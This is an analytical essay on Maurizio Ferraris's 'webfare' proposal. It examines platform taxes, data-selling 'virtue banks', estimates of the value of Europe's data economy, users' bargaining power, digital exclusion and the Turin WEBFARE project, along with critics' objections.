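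Ferraris could reply that such training still depends on people, because a language model that generates its own exercises first learned language from human writing. Models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models also tend to lose the rarer cases, which is a reason to keep mixing in human material. But a developer may be able to rely on human text collected years ago and need little that is new. In that case, people would be owed something more like a royalty on past writing than a wage for what they do online today.

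He has a better reply when the data are about what people want. An airline can't use a simulation to predict how many people will want to go to Madrid next month unless the simulation draws on recent records of real travellers, because tastes and circumstances change. Records of consumption should therefore keep their value for advertising and profiling.

Automation is more doubtful, and this matters because Ferraris expected it, together with profiling, to become the platforms' main source of income. For tasks that a computer can't check, developers may still need people to write examples and judge answers. They can pay specialists for this work, which is closer to the hidden labour Casilli describes than to watching videos.

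## Webfare and the distribution of value

In the last chapter of the 2023 draft, Ferraris raises a problem that follows from his own forecast. Automation increases the supply of goods and reduces the number of jobs, but people who have lost their wages "cannot buy goods, and the system collapses". The only solution he sees requires consumption itself to produce value, which someone can then turn into money and put back into circulation.

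### Lost wages and unmet needs

A man who loses his job is as hungry as before, but the baker won't bake for him unless he can pay. His need alone doesn't create what economists call effective demand, which is demand backed by money. His phone may record that he stopped outside the bakery, but the record is of little help because nobody will pay much to advertise bread to someone who can't afford it.

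Ferraris faces a difficulty here, because much of the value of consumers' data comes from what consumers spend. Suppose a factory replaces workers who earned a million euros a year with machines that cost 200,000. The workers have a million less to spend, and the factory has 800,000 more for its owners, for investment or for price cuts. If the factory pays 50,000 for data about what its former workers want, and all of that money reaches them, they recover a twentieth of their wages.

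Ferraris can justify a larger share for the workers by treating part of the 800,000 as a return on data, since he thinks people's records train the machines. How much this adds depends on the machine, because recorded texts contribute a great deal to a translation program, while data from people's browsing helps very little in building a welding robot.

He also expects automation to make life cheaper. In *Don Chisciotte e il web*, Ferraris says that people need much less money for good services than they did in the last century. But renting a home, he concedes, costs more than it did a few decades ago, and rent is one of the hardest bills to avoid for people who lose their wages.

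### From a platform tax to virtue banks

In that 2019 article, Ferraris wanted the state to tax the platforms and spend the money on welfare, the environment and education. People who couldn't do the creative jobs left over by machines would be paid for their consumption. Banks use profiling systems to identify people who are unlikely to repay a loan, and Ferraris suggested that the state could use the same systems to support those people by working out how much to pay them.

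Two years later, in *La Stampa*, Ferraris added a way to measure what to tax. If users demanded money for their data, the platforms would have to pay them something, however little. The authorities could then use these payments, like receipts from a bar, to see how much value a platform produces in Europe. He didn't trust the companies' accounts, and remarked that Amazon declares modest profits although Jeff Bezos's former wife received a divorce settlement equal to Austria's GDP. The settlement was worth less than a tenth of that. It also consisted of shares, whose price reflects the future profits investors expect, so it isn't evidence of hidden profits.

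Pezzano explains the tax partly as compensation for the people who suffer most when the Web eliminates whole types of job. This justification is simpler than the one based on unpaid work, because it doesn't require anyone to accept that watching videos is work. His questions about who would collect the tax, and where the taxed companies would be based, are harder to answer. Ferraris specified a European tax in 2021, but EU tax measures generally need the agreement of every member state, including Ireland, where several of the platforms have their European headquarters.

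By 2023 Ferraris saw another obstacle to taxation. Platforms sell data to airlines and other companies in private deals, and a state can't easily tax a value it can't measure. He still thought taxation had a place, but he now relied mainly on virtue banks.

A member of a virtue bank authorises it to request her data from the platforms. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives her the right to receive the personal data she has provided to a company and to have them sent to another. Ferraris adds that since March 2022 users can obtain syntactic data too. He seems to mean the Digital Markets Act, which EU negotiators agreed on that month and which obliges the largest platforms to hand over data that users generate through their activity. The bank combines her data with its own records, such as those of her income and payments, and sells what it learns from all its members' data combined.

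It also manages her permissions and charges the platforms for using her data. Ferraris wants it to eventually run its own platform, where people contribute data for social purposes, much as Italian taxpayers assign 0.8 per cent of their income tax to a church or the state. The comparison is slightly too favourable to his scheme, since the taxpayer owes the tax anyway, whereas someone who donates data gives up some privacy.

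Ferraris admits that cooperative banks and local health authorities are much smaller than commercial platforms and less skilled at interpreting data. He thinks these institutions' well-ordered records partly make up for this, and that universities can supply the expertise. He also insists on involving specialists in the relevant field, because a data scientist who finds a pattern in medical records is not a doctor.

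A bigger problem is that portability gives the bank only a copy of the data. The platform keeps the original, along with its conclusions about the user, which the portability right doesn't cover. An airline could then buy its forecast from either seller, and competition would push the price down. Ferraris sees it as an advantage that people can share data without losing them, but this also makes data hard to sell at a high price.

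It also weakens his claim that webfare creates new value, whereas traditional welfare has to divide existing value. A hospital creates something new if it combines its members' data and diagnoses a disease earlier, but when a bank sells an airline the forecast that a platform would have sold it, the bank just receives the money instead of the platform.

### A billion euros and basic income

Ferraris imagines a virtue bank that has a million account holders and makes a billion euros from their data. It could pay each of them 1,000 euros a year, or about 83 euros a month, which would be a small bonus for a comfortable account holder. He would rather it divided the money among 100,000 poor people who have no bank account but do have a mobile phone, and who open a data account at the bank. Each would receive 10,000 euros, or about 833 euros a month, which could pay their rent.

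Ferraris expects most members to agree to this. They already have money, and he supposes they are generous, since they usually deplore the greed of the platforms. Anyone who disagrees can stay out or sell their data for themselves. But people can complain about Google without giving anything up, so their complaints are weak evidence that they would give up 1,000 euros a year.

A universal basic income would go to everyone, with no conditions, and a state would normally fund it from taxes. Webfare is selective and voluntary, and its money comes from data. Ferraris also justifies it differently, as mutual aid among people who have all helped to create the value, in which those with an income give up their share. In his La Stampa article, he said that the money should help people retrain after losing their jobs, and should be neither a handout to all nor a "citizen's income". Italy's scheme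 of that name was in fact means-tested, so its choice of recipients was closer to webfare's than to a basic income's.

In Ferraris's example, selecting recipients gives each of them ten times as much, but somebody has to choose them. Ferraris rejects merit as the basis for choosing because people disagree about who deserves what, yet they also disagree about who needs what. A bank with 300,000 applicants and money for 100,000 has to compare a family behind on its rent with a man who needs dental treatment. A basic income avoids that comparison and doesn't depend on a million people staying generous.

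Ferraris's scheme is also less voluntary for the recipients than for the donors, because a poor person who refuses to open a data account may lose 10,000 euros, while a well-off member who values her privacy can leave without losing anything.

### The price of Europe's data

The billion euros is an invented figure. For the real economy, Ferraris says that the digital data economy in Europe reached 94 billion euros in 2019, a sum that excludes financial records and other protected personal information. Webfare's media page includes the opening of an article of August 2025 in which he describes the EU as a confederation of 450 million inhabitants. Dividing the one figure by the other gives

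94,000,000,000 ÷ 450,000,000 ≈ 209 euros per person per year,

or about 17 euros a month. Someone who earns 1,500 euros a month makes 18,000 a year, so an equal share of the entire data economy would replace just over 1 per cent of that wage. The true share may be smaller still, because Britain was a member in 2019 and the 94 billion may include it.

Giving the money only to people in need would make it go further. The 94 billion euros would pay 18,000 euros a year to about 5.2 million people, but the EU has had around 13 million unemployed in recent years, before any large wave of automation. No virtue bank could collect the whole sum either, because it has to cover the costs and profits of the companies that now receive it.

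At 209 euros per member, a bank with a million members would make 209 million euros, not a billion. It could pay 10,000 euros each to 20,900 people, and would need about 48 members for each recipient instead of ten. Ferraris expects the bank to earn more per member by combining platform data with its own records. He may be right, but his example works only if the combined data is worth nearly five times the average.

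Other estimates are much larger because they include the effects of data throughout the economy. In its 2020 data strategy, the European Commission valued the EU's data economy at 301 billion euros in 2018 and forecast 829 billion for 2025, or about 1,840 euros per person. These figures count money that already goes to workers as wages and to companies as profits, so although they show that data matter a great deal to European business, they don't show that a fund of that size is available to share out.

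Ferraris thinks a proper market would determine what data are worth, once investors other than the platforms enter it and there are public criteria for interpreting data. A market would produce prices, which would help a tax authority, but those prices might be low.

### Bargaining power

Ferraris sees the Web's dependence on humanity as a "foothold for reversing the balance of power" between users and platforms. That dependence is real, but it doesn't give any one person a strong bargaining position. Humanity can't live without water, yet a litre of tap water costs almost nothing, because its price depends on what one more litre is worth and what it costs to supply.

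Users are in a similar position. If they all left a platform together, it would collapse, but if one user leaves, the platform is barely affected and she loses touch with her friends. Even a virtue bank with a million members would represent only about 0.2 per cent of the EU's population. Ferraris recognises the problem in his slogan "Consumers of the world unite!", but uniting is the difficult part, and the Web's need for humanity doesn't by itself bring users together.

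Human need may even weaken the users' position. Ferraris stresses that an organism can't postpone its needs, while a machine can wait. In a negotiation, the side that can wait usually does better. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in 1982 with a model in which two sides take turns to propose how to divide a sum, and any delay reduces what it is worth to them. The side that makes the first offer gets a share of

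(1 − b) / (1 − ab),

where a is the fraction of the value that this side keeps after one round of delay, and b is the fraction that the other side keeps. Suppose the sum is 100 euros, and a round's delay leaves the platforms with 99 per cent of its value but users with only 90 per cent. Users then get about 9 euros if they make the first offer, and about 8 if the platforms do.

Users can put pressure on a platform without consuming less, by refusing it permission to use their data. This is the best argument for a virtue bank, which could refuse on behalf of all its members, as a union can call a strike. But like strikers, the members would have to be willing to make a sacrifice. They would lose a free service, or have to accept a worse version of it, for the sake of payments that mostly go to other people.

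In *Maurizio Ferraris*, a review of *Documanità*, Persichetti and Santalucia (2021) argue that Ferraris notices but underestimates the unequal power of users and platforms. They point out that platforms use points, prizes and leaderboards to make people increasingly dependent on their services. If they are right, a boycott is harder to organise than one would expect from the number of users. They also object that taxing platforms leaves open who owns the data and whether it should be private or common property.

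The virtue bank partly meets this objection, since its members decide who may request their data and for what purpose. It doesn't settle who owns the data, because the platform keeps its copy. Even legal ownership wouldn't be enough, since, as Ferraris points out, users can't do much with their data by themselves.

### People without data

Ferraris writes that even people without a penny generate valuable data, "provided they are connected". That condition excludes many of the people with the greatest needs. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. An old woman who has no phone and can't afford heating would be among the first to receive help if the bank allocated it by need, but the last if it allocated help by how much data people generate.

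In the draft, Ferraris describes the recipients as people who have no income but have contributed to the value, which would leave out a woman in need whose activity has never been recorded. Elsewhere he gives a better answer, that the value should return to humanity as a whole because one person's data are worth little. On that view she has a claim as a human being, even without a record of her activity. But then, as in an ordinary welfare state, her claim rests on her need, and that need has produced none of the value.

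Even among people who are online, those in greater need may have less valuable data. Ferraris says that a poor person's data are more important than those of the richest because they are more representative of the average. This makes sense for forecasting what most people will do, but advertisers pay more to reach people with money. In the last quarter of 2023, Meta reported revenue of about 68 dollars per Facebook user in the United States and Canada, and about 5.50 dollars in Asia and the Pacific. A virtue bank would therefore do best by recruiting rich members and giving the money to poor ones. That is sensible, but it makes the scheme look more like charity than a return on what the poor produce.

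### The Turin project

Ferraris is now trying to put webfare into practice with Tania Cerquitelli, a computer scientist at the Politecnico di Torino. In *WEBFARE (FISA 2022)*, they planned to start in April 2024 with Cassa Centrale Banca, a cooperative bank, but the project began on 1 September 2025 and will run until 31 August 2028, according to the Università di Torino's *Web Fairness and Resilience (WEBFARE)*. Italy's Ministry of University and Research is providing 1.53 million euros, according to the Politecnico di Torino's *Trasformare i dati del web in un nuovo bene comune* (2025). The Politecnico leads the project, and the University of Turin's share is 38,238 euros, about 2.5 per cent of the total.

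The Politecnico is to build a platform for collecting data, with a "data pedigree" that lets users trace each item and check its origin. The announcement also describes a possible trial based on a Swiss pension fund. The fund would ask its members for a "digital twin" of their data, which it could then market, for instance by lending the data or selling them on an exchange. The proceeds would help finance the fund without raising members' contributions.

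At the European average of 209 euros a year, this would bring in 17 euros a month per member. For someone who pays in 300 euros a month, that is a useful supplement of about 6 per cent. But the money would go to people who already have a pension fund, not to those in greatest need, so even a successful trial would test only whether an institution can sell its members' data, not whether the members are willing to give the proceeds away.

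Webfare's *Your social value* names Italy's social security institute INPS, the finance ministry and the university computing consortium Cineca as strategic partners. It also describes plans for alternative credit scoring for workers in insecure jobs. This could help a courier who pays his bills on time but has no permanent contract, though it could hurt one whose records show that he often runs out of money. Either courier would have to repay any loan he received.

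Webfare's list of publications in 2026 has no results from a pension-fund trial. It includes research on forecasting surface water, data for self-driving cars and the effects of AI on women's work. One paper, more directly useful to a virtue bank, covers machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model without damaging the rest. A bank would need something like it if a member withdrew her consent. In another study, 202 workers rated 171 workplace tasks to show which they find meaningless. That study is closer to Ferraris's ideas about automation than to the distribution of money.

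### Digital communism and its critics

Since 2025 Ferraris has called the political version of the proposal digital communism. It takes from communism the principle of distribution according to need. The platforms would keep their servers, customers and copies of the data. In the headline of his November 2025 interview with *La Stampa*, he dreams of a communism "without expropriation and violence".

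Díaz Perojo thinks Ferraris's philosophy is much more developed than the institutions he proposes. He describes the virtue banks as provocative intuitions rather than detailed or legally workable proposals, and says that Ferraris relies on technical and legal control that users hardly have today. The draft leaves many practical questions open, such as who would govern a virtue bank, who would compensate members after a leak, and what would stop a hospital from selling its findings to an insurer that then raises the patients' premiums.

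Participants on a mailing list hosted by the Politecnico raised the privacy objection in November 2025, after Masera (2025) drew attention to the book in *Comunismo digitale (una proposta politica)*. One called the idea "tragically unfeasible". Another, signing as 380°, complained that the project doesn't distinguish personal data, which need protection, from social data, which people could reasonably exploit. 380° favours software that prevents third parties from building anyone's digital twin, and fears that such software is incompatible with a project to sell such twins. Ferraris replied through an intermediary that he was working with Cerquitelli's group and that they were still looking into these questions with the technologists.

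Ferraris gave a fuller defence in the *Corriere della Sera* on 23 December 2025, in reply to an editorial by Paolo Benanti and Sebastiano Maffettone that called for an ethics to defend the human. He replied that ethical appeals achieve little alone, and that people disagree about the good. He preferred to use digital capital to top up pension funds in an ageing world, to run an efficient health service without raising taxes, or to support people who have lost their jobs but still produce data. He argued that this is possible because Europeans have a legal right to request their data from American platforms and are free to combine it on philanthropic ones. He wrote that they have no such right against Chinese platforms, but the regulation that grants it also applies to Chinese companies that serve people in the EU, such as TikTok.

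Ferraris named privacy rules as one of the obstacles, saying they confuse freedom with secrecy. Yet the portability right he relies on is part of the EU's main privacy law. The rules that restrict what a platform may do with a member's data also give a virtue bank something to negotiate over, because companies would have no reason to pay for data they could use without permission.

Ferraris admitted that the attempt might fail, but thought that people had a duty to make it. He presented this as Kant's categorical imperative, saying that you must act for the benefit of humanity because you can. Kant is known for the opposite inference, that if a person ought to do something, he can do it. People can do many things for humanity's benefit, including paying higher taxes for pensions and health care, so webfare isn't a duty just because it is possible.
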